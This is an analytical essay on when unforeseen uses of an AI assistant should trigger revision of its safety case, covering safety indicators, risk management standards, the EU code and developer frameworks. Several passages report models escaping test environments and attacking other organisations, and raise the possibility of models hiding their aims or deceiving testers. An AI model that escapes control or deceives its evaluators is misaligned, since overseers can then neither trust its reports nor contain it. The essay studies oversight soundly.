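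Their calculation combines test results with results from operation, so it assumes that the tests represent operation. Denney and Pai say that the safety case would have to provide evidence for this. For the office assistant, that is the claim in doubt. If the company combined its old test results with new ones about dosing, thousands of good answers about spreadsheets could obscure a few dozen dangerous ones about blood thinners. The company would have to assess the dosing answers separately.

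### Uses that nobody thought to measure

The company could create the dosing indicator because someone there had written down a premise about dosing. Suppose cleaners start asking the assistant which products they can mix. No indicator covers chemicals, so every measurement could stay within its limit while the assistant recommends a mixture that produces a poisonous gas.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no breach, and that a large safety case has too many claims for developers to give each one an indicator. So a breach is much stronger evidence of a problem than the absence of a breach is evidence of safety.

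*Defeater Cards* objects that frameworks for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and do not support contextual changes. The first part seems right, because Hawkins and Ryan Conmy search for events that could "foreseeably occur", and a use that nobody foresaw won't be among them.

The second part is too strong. *Defeater Cards* cites *Safety Case Maintenance*, a 2021 review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima of 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020. The reviewers knew of none that dealt with changes in contextual assumptions, so an engineer had to recheck by hand every argument that depended on a changed assumption. But they credited one platform, AMASS, with some support for such changes, and Habli's rule about traffic density looks like another exception. Two years after the review, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy included an indicator for changes in the conditions in which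 a car operates. Developers can therefore monitor an assumption about context if they have written it down. The main difficulty is with unwritten assumptions, which the discovery of a new use often exposes.

In reply to the worry about total surprises, Habli says that almost all theories of safety indicate that accidents are rarely complete surprises. The information existed, but it was hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people gave it low priority. That is plausible for an AI assistant, because if the company keeps logs, they would contain the questions about cleaning products from the first day. But someone still has to look for them, and a threshold for dosing gives nobody a reason to look for questions about chemicals.

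### Can a general indicator catch surprises?

Developers can try to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest comparing features of a car's camera images, such as light levels, surfaces and colours, with those in the test images. Any image outside the range of the tests is a trigger, so the developer doesn't have to predict every strange scene. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) likewise proposes monitoring that lets a system detect that it is exposed to a "yet unknown hazardous condition", react immediately and start a redesign.

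For the office assistant, a general indicator could be the share of conversations, u, that match no category the company has assessed. By the calculation the company used for dosing, unmatched conversations can add at most u to the overall rate of harmful replies. This bound covers every unmatched use, including those nobody has imagined. A limit on u would therefore be a better premise than a limit on dosing requests alone, provided the company could keep u small.

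It may not be able to. If 5% of conversations match no category, the limit allows up to 50 harmful conversations per thousand, which no reviewer should accept. If dosing were one of the unmatched uses, a rise from 1 to 5 requests per thousand would increase u only from 5% to 5.4%, which the company might mistake for ordinary variation. The company would probably do better to group similar unmatched conversations and have staff read any fast-growing group.

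Some new uses would also match an old category. For example, a carer might ask for an email telling a colleague how many tablets to give a patient. That would count as help with drafting, which the company has assessed. Camera images have the same problem, since a scene with ordinary light and colours can contain an object that is new to the detector. Someone still has to decide which features make a conversation or an image unfamiliar, and can choose the wrong ones.

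Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that measure how well the others work. One would flag any loss that happened without a breach lower down in the safety case. That could catch a complete surprise, though only after the harm. Another would flag repeated breaches of the same indicator before engineers have finished analysing the earlier ones, which suggests the engineers can't keep up.

The evidence that any of this works in practice is thin. Ratiu and colleagues had yet to validate their proposal, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left the question of how effective their monitors are in operation to later work. Denney and Pai have built preliminary software that shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its condition. More recently, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposed using indicators to adjust confidence in an argument while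 the system runs. But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which concerns robots that work alongside people, found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

For AI assistants, the study of Copilot by Costa-Gomes and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests a company can count requests on the scale a dosing indicator needs. But the researchers sorted conversations into topics afterwards, which is easier than noticing a new and dangerous topic as it emerges.

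A company could test its general indicator by removing a familiar use, such as translation, from its list of assessed categories and measuring how common that use must become to breach the indicator. If translation could grow to 1 in 50 conversations unnoticed, dosing probably could too, and the company should not dismiss an analyst's doubt just because its indicators showed no breach.

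## The view that new uses belong in risk management, with the argument revised when materially undermined

Suppose the share of conversations that ask the office assistant for a dose rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The premise in the safety case is now false, and a company that relied on indicators would reopen the case. A risk manager would first ask how much more harm the change could do. Say the tests found 2 harmful replies per thousand conversations, and the reviewers were willing to accept 5. By the calculation the company used at sign-off, the overall rate can't exceed the tested rate plus the share of dosing requests:

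at 1 in 1,000: 2 + 1 = 3 per thousand

at 1 in 500: 2 + 2 = 4 per thousand

at 1 in 200: 2 + 5 = 7 per thousand

At 1 in 500, the assistant stays within the limit even if every answer about a dose is harmful. A company that considered how badly a wrong dose can hurt someone would need a stricter limit for doses. If risk management underpins the safety case, as Feakins and colleagues hold, the company should record the growth in its hazard log, test the assistant's answers about doses, add a safeguard if they are poor, and correct the figure at the next scheduled revision. At 1 in 200, the old argument no longer shows that the risk is acceptable, so the company has to revise it right away.

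### How makers of medical devices sort new information

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has required manufacturers to work in roughly this way since 2000. Outsourced Pharma's *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019* quotes a short clause from the 2000 edition that required manufacturers to consider whether information received after release revealed unrecognised hazards, showed that an estimated risk was no longer acceptable, or otherwise invalidated the original assessment.

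All three questions could arise with the office assistant. The company knew at sign-off that some people would ask about doses, so growth in those requests changes its estimate of a known risk. If cleaners start asking which products they can mix, their requests reveal a hazard nobody had recognised. If both happen within a few months, the company should suspect that its pilot did not represent real use, which would be a fault in the original assessment.

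The 2019 edition keeps these principles but is more detailed. According to BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, manufacturers must first set up a system for collecting and reviewing information, which can include statistical analysis of trends. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, explains that a risk may stop being acceptable because the state of the art has changed. So a manufacturer might have to act even if its device and users haven't changed, for instance because competitors have found a way to make their devices safer. Trevino adds that manufacturers must decide whether to assess new risks or reassess old ones, and whether to act on devices already on the market.

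Under ISO 14971, a new use is enough to start a review if it is relevant to safety. But the review may only add an entry to the risk management file and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

### When the EU code requires an update

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models and covers "systemic" risks, broadly those large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The chapter usually wouldn't apply to a company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model, or to the danger of one user getting a wrong dose. Its rules are still worth studying because they are unusually explicit about when a written justification needs revising.

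Before releasing a model, a developer who has signed the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU regulator. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In safety-case terms, the assumptions are premises about usage, and the conditions are some of the argument's defeaters.

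They must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer described in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will.
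- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for example by undermining the external validity of the tests.

A new usage pattern can therefore be enough to justify revising the argument, even if the model is the same and nobody has been hurt. The third ground covers new usage patterns directly. The last ground, which concerns external validity, may cover them too. Tests have external validity when their results carry over to real conditions, which for the office assistant is the claim that tested use represents real use.

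The word "materially" gives developers a lot of room for judgement. A large change in use, such as a doubling of translation requests, might have no bearing on whether the model is safe, so it seems sensible to require an update only when the change matters to the justification. But a developer can judge that only if it knows which assumptions about use its justification depends on. This is a good reason for the code to make developers write those assumptions down.

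Developers also can't avoid the rule by not looking for new uses, because the code requires them to monitor models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. Its suggested methods include searching public forums and social media for patterns of use.

The grounds that require an update also require the developer to go through the full process of identifying and analysing the systemic risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, though it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

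Under the code, developers should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, but they have 10 days to make an initial report of a death that involves their model and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. That rule can't apply to a new use, because people have already started by the time the developer finds out.

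For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this scheduled update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. These conditions don't include how people use the model, so a developer could skip the update even if people had begun to use an unchanged model very differently. The developer would still have to update a materially undermined justification, but only if it had noticed the new use and judged that it mattered.

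Signing the code is voluntary, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, including by recalling models.

### What developers' own frameworks respond to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still presented it as the current version in December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both particular threats and the overall level of risk.

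Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, and it then has 30 days to publish. A new use of an existing model is not one of these cases.

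Use does matter elsewhere in the policy, which lists its thresholds for stronger safeguards under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model that already had this capacity could cross the threshold because a government department started to depend on it. Anthropic would have to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it thought this had happened, but it would not have to publish the report early.

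A new use can go months without appearing in a published analysis. Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on August 14, 2026 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the third comes six months after the second, a usage pattern that began on July 16 might not be covered until mid-February, seven months later. A use that doubled every two months would have grown elevenfold by then. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that a coverage date a month before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while ago. However, Anthropic can strengthen its safeguards between reports, so users may be better protected than the latest report indicates.

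OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also responds mainly to capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

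OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. So a more capable model and a security incident prompted the 2026 changes, not new requests from customers. The monitoring might well reveal a new use, but whether OpenAI should then revise a written argument is a separate question. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a framework for such arguments that the company was still working on in September.

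*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they say. Whether a new use calls for a revision therefore depends largely on what a company has written in its own framework. How detailed these frameworks must be is one of the choices that, according to Singer and colleagues, California has to make as it puts the law into practice. A company that wanted to be specific could borrow from the EU code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that also draws on SB 53 and includes a section on updating model reports.

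The EU code and Anthropic's policy set out their timing most clearly, and they differ most over new uses and unchanged models:

| Situation | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| People start using an existing model very differently | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time, if the change is material | Cover the change in the next Risk Report, if it affects catastrophic risk |
| The developer releases a significantly more capable model | Write the Model Report before release | Publish an analysis of the model's risks on release |
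| Six months pass and the model is the same | Skip the scheduled update | Publish a Risk Report anyway |

### Why manage the risk first?

A company can often make its product safer much faster than it can revise a safety case. In 2024, Anthropic planned to start patching any new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) at once. If it couldn't patch one immediately, it would adjust the model's instructions instead and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. Someone about to ask the office assistant how much warfarin to take also needs the company to act quickly, and a better-argued safety case wouldn't help them.

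This is a good argument for acting quickly, but a weaker one for not reopening the safety case. Under Assurance 2.0, the company can add a filter on the first day, but it can't treat the top claim as supported again before someone has examined whether the filter works.

A better reason for not reopening the case each time is that the work should be in proportion to the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its first threat in about sixty pages, not counting the appendix. If Anthropic had to reconsider all of that whenever people found a new use for one of its models, it would never finish. Under the EU code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers can begin with light, automated tests at chosen points and widen the assessment if the results are worrying. The company that sells the office assistant could similarly run a few hundred dosing questions through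 it in an afternoon and use the results to decide how much more work the new use needs.

Frequent revision can also make the work worse. Anthropic used to evaluate its models every three months, but found that its teams were prioritizing finishing evaluations over developing more comprehensive tests and better methods. It extended the interval to six months in 2024. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the extra time had improved it. Developers benefit from having fewer deadlines, so this isn't neutral evidence. Still, a team that had to reopen its safety case every week would plausibly soon rush its revisions.

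The consequences of a report also affect whether people make it. An analyst who knows that a single note about dosing will call the company's approval into question may wait until she is sure. If the note only adds an entry to a log, she can write it the same day. The EU code similarly provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The worry about Assurance 2.0's alternatives points the other way, since a company may avoid investigating if only confirmed problems count. Both effects seem real, and a company could reduce both by making doubts easy to record and setting a deadline for investigating them.

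### A growing log and an unexamined argument

The main objection to this view is that engineers can handle each new use competently without anyone asking whether the overall argument still holds. Suppose the company logs twelve unforeseen uses over a year. Besides asking which cleaning products they can mix, people ask the assistant how to rewire a plug, what to do when a dog has eaten chocolate, and whether a garden mushroom is edible. Each time, the engineers test the answers, add a safeguard and record that the remaining risk is acceptable.

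They may be right all twelve times, and the combined risk may still be within the limit. But the company has been wrong twelve times about what people would use its assistant for, and it should expect another unforeseen use in about a month. The claim that tested use represents real use is no longer credible. The hazard log doesn't record this problem because it lists only uses the company has already found, and the remaining danger comes from others.

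One reply is that risk management requires people to look at the whole as well as the parts. The medical-device standard (ISO, 2019) has a separate clause on evaluating overall residual risk. The EU code requires developers to decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each identified risk, and Anthropic promises an overall assessment in every Risk Report. These requirements are useful, but an assessment that only adds up known risks would miss the problem in the example, where the total is acceptable.

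Requirements about the assessment itself come closer to answering the objection. The 2000 edition of ISO 14971 required a check on whether anything had invalidated the original assessment, and the EU code makes damage to the external validity of tests a ground for an update. Either requirement could apply to the twelve surprises, but only if someone considers them together. A company that judged each one immaterial as it arrived may see no reason to do that.

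Scheduled reports give developers an occasion to revisit the argument. Anthropic's August report set out its case on misaligned AI as numbered claims, much as a safety case would. One claim is that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through use inside the company. Another is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", which works like a side claim because it means that the report has considered the threats that matter. A year of unforeseen and dangerous uses would count against that claim even if Anthropic had dealt with every one. A report of this kind is close to a safety case that the developer reopens two to four times a year.

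These reviews can also change the conclusion. According to The Next Web, the August report downgraded the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. This is better evidence for the view than any rule, because it shows a developer publicly revising its own assessment when the next report was due.

The same report also shows the limits of reviewing on a schedule. Anthropic disclosed in it that, over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. This was a gap in the safeguards rather than a new use by the public, but it would invalidate any argument that assumed every conversation passed through the filters. The gap lasted nearly twice the longest interval that the policy allows between reports, and a regular review can correct an argument only after someone has found the fault.

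A change in Anthropic's own policy makes the objection harder to dismiss. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the first version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now finds fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. If a system's safety is judged by an argument rather than a list of safeguards, adding a safeguard for each new use is not enough, because someone also has to check that the argument still works.

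The company could do this without reopening its safety case for every new use. Each log entry could record which claim in the case the use counts against, and the company could agree to re-examine any claim once three entries count against it. The threshold of three would be a judgement, and a single use that could kill people should be enough on its own. At one surprise a month, the company would have reached the threshold after three months and re-examined its claim that tested use represents real use before adding nine more safeguards.

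## The view that safety cases for advanced AI are too weak for reopening to mean much

Supporters of Assurance 2.0, of safety indicators and of risk management disagree about when a new use should reopen a safety case, but they all assume that the case originally gave people a good reason to trust the system. Sceptics doubt this for the most capable AI models. If the argument never established the top claim, finding a new use leaves that claim as unestablished as before. Under Assurance 2.0, for example, a claim that is already unsupported stays unsupported when someone adds another defeater. A company could reopen such a case, deal with the new use and close the case again without making the top claim any better supported than it was at the first sign-off.

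### Nobody knows what a compelling case would look like

Westover criticises a proposal called safety-case-based pacing. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore have to rely on "unprincipled judgements", under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expects companies to keep developing AI dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

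If the auditors insist on a compelling argument, they have to block every dangerous model, perhaps for years. Westover considers this a drawback, though a smaller one, because an adversary might build powerful AI first. If the auditors accept a weaker argument, they have no agreed basis for deciding how weak it can be, and may treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover also expects risk assessments to fail to find strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. An auditor with only a vague worry would find it hard to justify an expensive halt.

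Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure shows how little an approval can be worth. Suppose auditors approve 99% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones. As evidence of safety, their approval scores:

(0.99 − 0.95) / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

If they approved 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, an approval would score 0.8. These percentages are invented, but they show why a sceptic isn't much interested in reopening a safety case. Suspending an approval that scored 0.02 gives people almost no reason to change their minds about the model.

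Recent events at OpenAI support the claim about pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In October, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks staff can't be careful enough when they hurry from one release to the next. OpenAI replied that it is still improving how it handles safety and security.

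This is evidence about one company, and neither report describes auditors approving a bad safety case. Companies also sometimes stop despite pressure. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September. But that pause came after earlier fixes had proved insufficient, and a company would probably find it harder to stop because of a gap in a safety case's argument.

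Westover also argues that if regulators block only dangerous deployments, companies have a reason to release fewer models to the public and to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, so people learn less about what the models can do. A rule that reopens a safety case for every new use could discourage monitoring in the same way.

The argument is much weaker for the office assistant. The company can find out whether it gives safe doses without any new science, by having pharmacists mark a sample of its answers. There is no comparable way to check whether a far more capable model is hiding its aims. Westover's alternatives include keeping models out of AI research for their first six months and limiting the computing power that companies spend on that research. These measures might slow down AI development, but they wouldn't help the company decide whether its assistant should go on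 answering questions about warfarin. Westover still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of progress, and assessing a product's risk requires assumptions about how people use it.

### Does arguing for safety distort the evidence?

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is that people who set out to show that a model is safe will look harder for evidence that it is than for evidence that it is not.

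The dosing count shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose the monitoring software reports five times as many dosing requests as the premise allows. A team that has to defend the safety case will naturally check whether the software has counted questions about fertiliser. It has less reason to check whether the software has missed carers who ask for help drafting an email about a patient's tablets. Both errors are plausible, but if the team corrects only the first, the count will be too low.

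Safety engineers have worried about this for years. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the Nimrod crash, complains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that military safety cases argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and so became self-fulfilling prophecies. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on managing risk. He also repeats the advice of the safety engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. The Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

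A new name probably wouldn't help much if the same people wrote the document to the same deadline. Assigning someone to argue the other side would be more useful. Greenblatt's objection is also a reason to settle the counting method before the results come in, because the team can then correct errors in both directions without knowing which correction helps its case.

### A fault in practice, not in the method

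Feakins and colleagues also think that safety cases for AI are weak, but their reason differs from Westover's, though the two are easy to confuse. They argue that AI developers use the name but leave out much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers mostly write about cases that justify a release once development is over, with some monitoring afterwards.

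They compare safety cases for AI with those for aircraft engines. Engineers trust an engine because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. A case for an AI model too often rests only on the developer having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

Good test results alone give no reason to expect safe answers in uses that nobody tested. If the company had designed its assistant to pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist, that would be a reason to expect safe answers however many people asked, provided the assistant recognised the questions.

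Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A developer would have to explain in that argument why test results carry over to real use. A developer who leaves it out may never notice that the safety case depends on a premise about how the system will be used.

They think these faults can be fixed, and read Greenblatt's objection as a description of what they call paper safety, in which the case is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They propose collecting evidence about risks throughout development and building the argument from it. But they warn that the usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI, that they have worked in other industries, no longer applies if developers don't adopt the techniques those industries use.

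I find this convincing as a criticism of AI developers, but it doesn't answer Westover.

A developer could keep a safety case up to date for years and still have no compelling argument that the model isn't hiding its aims. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and they note that the field lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Better maintenance would help the office assistant's case more than it would help a case for a model that might deceive its testers.

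### The Nimrod's safety case

The best-known safety case to fail is the one for the Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe shortly after a Nimrod refuelled in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry findings quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

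Haddon-Cave found that the military had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The case was signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe.

Haddon-Cave also lists a change in use among seven factors that led to the loss. From the late 1990s the military flew its ageing Nimrods much more heavily, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This began before anyone started on the safety case, so it was hardly a surprise. But the crews and engineers who saw the heavier flying every day had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed, so they could not have pointed out that it no longer matched how they used the aircraft. An AI company could easily make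 the same mistake if the staff who read its usage logs have never seen the premises in its safety case.

According to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It did not blame the method, and Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the military to keep them, but to write them in-house, make them shorter, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role.

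This supports Feakins and colleagues' view that the fault is in the practice, but it also gives reason to doubt that better practice will be enough for AI. Everyone involved with the Nimrod could have understood that fuel burns when it touches a very hot pipe. If people under pressure can miss that for four years, they can certainly miss a flaw in an argument about a model that nobody fully understands.

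### What written premises are good for

One reply to the sceptics is that people can at least see when a written premise fails. The office company wrote down a figure for dosing requests, so an analyst can show that the figure is wrong. If the company had only announced that experts considered the assistant safe, she would have had nothing definite to contradict. Haddon-Cave similarly wants safety cases to have their workings on the outside, like the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

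Visibility has some value even when the argument as a whole is weak. Suppose the developer of a much more capable model has to rely on judgement to claim that the model has no hidden aims, but its safety case also states that a person approves every command the model runs. If customers start leaving the model to work unattended overnight, the claim about approval is no longer true. That claim may have been the best-supported part of the case, so learning that it is false matters even to someone who never believed the rest.

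But people have to look for problems, and someone has to act on what they find. Anyone who read the Nimrod's safety case closely could see the risks it left open, but it was signed off anyway.

OpenAI tried to address some of these problems in its guidelines on safety cases for training, published on 28 September 2026. It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

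卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary of the guidelines for a Chinese financial news site, describes the checks in more detail. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run at once.

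The dissent report is a sensible answer to Greenblatt's worry, though its author works for the same company as the people who want to train the model. The rule about pausing is stricter than most of what developers have promised for released products, because a problem that *might* invalidate the case is enough to trigger it. But the rule applies to training runs, so it would not require OpenAI to do anything about a released model if millions of people began asking it about medication. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and an aspiration to match aviation doesn't set a minimum standard below which the company should refuse to rely on a case.

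### When reopening has force

The sceptics are right that reopening a safety case achieves nothing if nobody relied on its argument. Reopening the Nimrod's case in 2005 might only have led to another PowerPoint presentation. A new use can count against an approval only if the developer wrote down the relevant premise before the use was discovered and the approval depended on that premise.

The first condition stops the company from choosing a convenient premise afterwards. If it had never recorded a figure for dosing requests, it could see a share of 1 in 200 and say it had always expected up to 1 in 100. An analyst might still have good reasons to think the assistant unsafe, but she couldn't show that the reviewers had approved something different.

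The second condition is harder to check because it concerns what the reviewers would have done if they had known. It helps if the file records a limit, such as the 5 harmful replies per thousand that the office assistant's reviewers would accept. With dosing requests at 1 in 200, the company can no longer show that the assistant stays within that limit. If the reviewers had known this, they would have had to refuse approval under their own limit, so the company has lost a reason the approval depended on.

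The company's next step is a fair test of the sceptics' prediction about commercial pressure. If it tests the dosing answers or restricts the assistant, the written limit has constrained it. If it raises the limit to 8 without new evidence about harm, the sceptics are right about that company, and reopening its safety case again would achieve very little.

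## Does the new use break a premise or add a hazard?

A written premise constrains a company only if someone notices when a new use has broken it. An engineer who learns that people ask the office assistant about medication could enter a hazard in the log and add a safeguard. She could also conclude that the argument for the assistant's safety has failed. Three questions, asked in order, can help her choose:

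1. Is the use within the stated scope of the safety case? If it isn't, the top claim may still be true, but it no longer describes what people are using.
2. Could the use cause a serious harm that the case doesn't list? If it could, the use has revealed a new hazard.
3. Does the evidence still represent real use, both in what people do and in how often they do it? If it doesn't, the test results no longer support the claim as they did.

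If the use is in scope, adds no hazard and leaves the evidence representative, the case already covered it and nothing changes.

The question of scope comes first because the questions about hazards and evidence test whether the argument supports its claim, and that matters less if the claim never covered the new use. An engineer who finds a new hazard should still ask about the evidence, because if nobody listed the hazard, probably nobody tested for it either.

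### Four findings about the office assistant

Suppose an analyst notices that requests for doses have doubled, from 1 in 8,000 conversations to 1 in 4,000. The safety case allows for up to 1 in 1,000, so the increase is no reason to doubt its argument, even if it surprises the people who sell the assistant. The analyst should still record the increase, because two more doublings would reach the limit.

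In one example of a new hazard, a factory's mechanics have the assistant summarise their handover meetings, and the next shift asks it what happened. Summarising meetings is in scope, and the company tested thousands of summaries. About 1 in 50 left out something important, which the company recorded as a quality fault. Then a summary fails to mention that someone has removed the guard from a cutting machine. The tests measured omissions accurately, and the factory's meetings are much like the ones in the tests. But nobody had considered that an omission could lead to a user losing a finger, so the company never counted summaries with omissions as harmful replies.

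Requests for doses pose a known hazard, but if they reach 1 in 200, the tests, which left out dosing, no longer represent real use.

Finally, suppose the scope covers an assistant that writes text for a person to read, and a clinic connects it to an ordering system and lets it order tablets with nobody checking. Everything in the safety case may still be true of the text the assistant writes, but the scope doesn't cover placing orders unchecked. The company can cut off the clinic's connection, or it can widen the scope, which would require a new argument and new tests.

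A company could abuse the question about scope by declaring every awkward use outside it. It might say, for example, that advice about medication isn't office work. But the reviewers approved the release of the whole product. If a third of its conversations are out of scope, the claim they relied on doesn't cover those conversations.

When developers release general-purpose AI for open-ended use, hardly any ordinary request would be out of scope. This makes it harder to determine whether a new use breaks a premise or adds a hazard, because developers have to find the hazards of almost anything people might do with the AI and show that their tests represent those uses.

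### Why a new hazard usually breaks a premise too

It's tempting to treat the missing warning as just another hazard. The company would enter it in the log, make the assistant list safety warnings separately, and move on. But most safety cases argue hazard by hazard, and such an argument has this form:

(hazards 1 to n are under control) and (hazards 1 to n are all the significant ones) → the risk is acceptable

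The statement that these are all the significant hazards is a side claim. Barrett and colleagues call such side claims completeness claims, and in their checklist for developers they recommend writing one down wherever a step depends on having found every relevant case. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) would expect a developer making a full safety case to show that it has identified every major area of risk, and that the risks are acceptable together as well as individually.

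A newly discovered significant hazard is a counterexample to the completeness claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim then becomes unsupported, even if every listed hazard is under control.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some defeaters may reveal hazards nobody had considered, and the factory's summary shows that a hazard can also reveal a defeater. In Bloomfield and colleagues' example of the electrician's new light, the reviewer's objection challenges a completeness claim, because the argument considers only whether the parts work now. They suggest defining "OK" as working now and for a stated time, under a stated pattern of use, and adding a branch to the argument to cover the future.

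The repair for the factory can be just as limited. The company adds omitted warnings to its list of hazards, tests how often summaries omit them, and shows that its safeguard works. The parts of the case about insulting letters or dosing stay the same. But the company also has to claim that the longer list is complete, even though its method of finding hazards missed this one.

Missing one hazard doesn't prove that the method was bad. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. The reason the company missed the hazard matters more. If everyone who drew up the list of hazards worked in an office, the company should ask people in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals what else it has missed.

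The company could also have two teams search for hazards separately. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, a standard way to estimate the total is:

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

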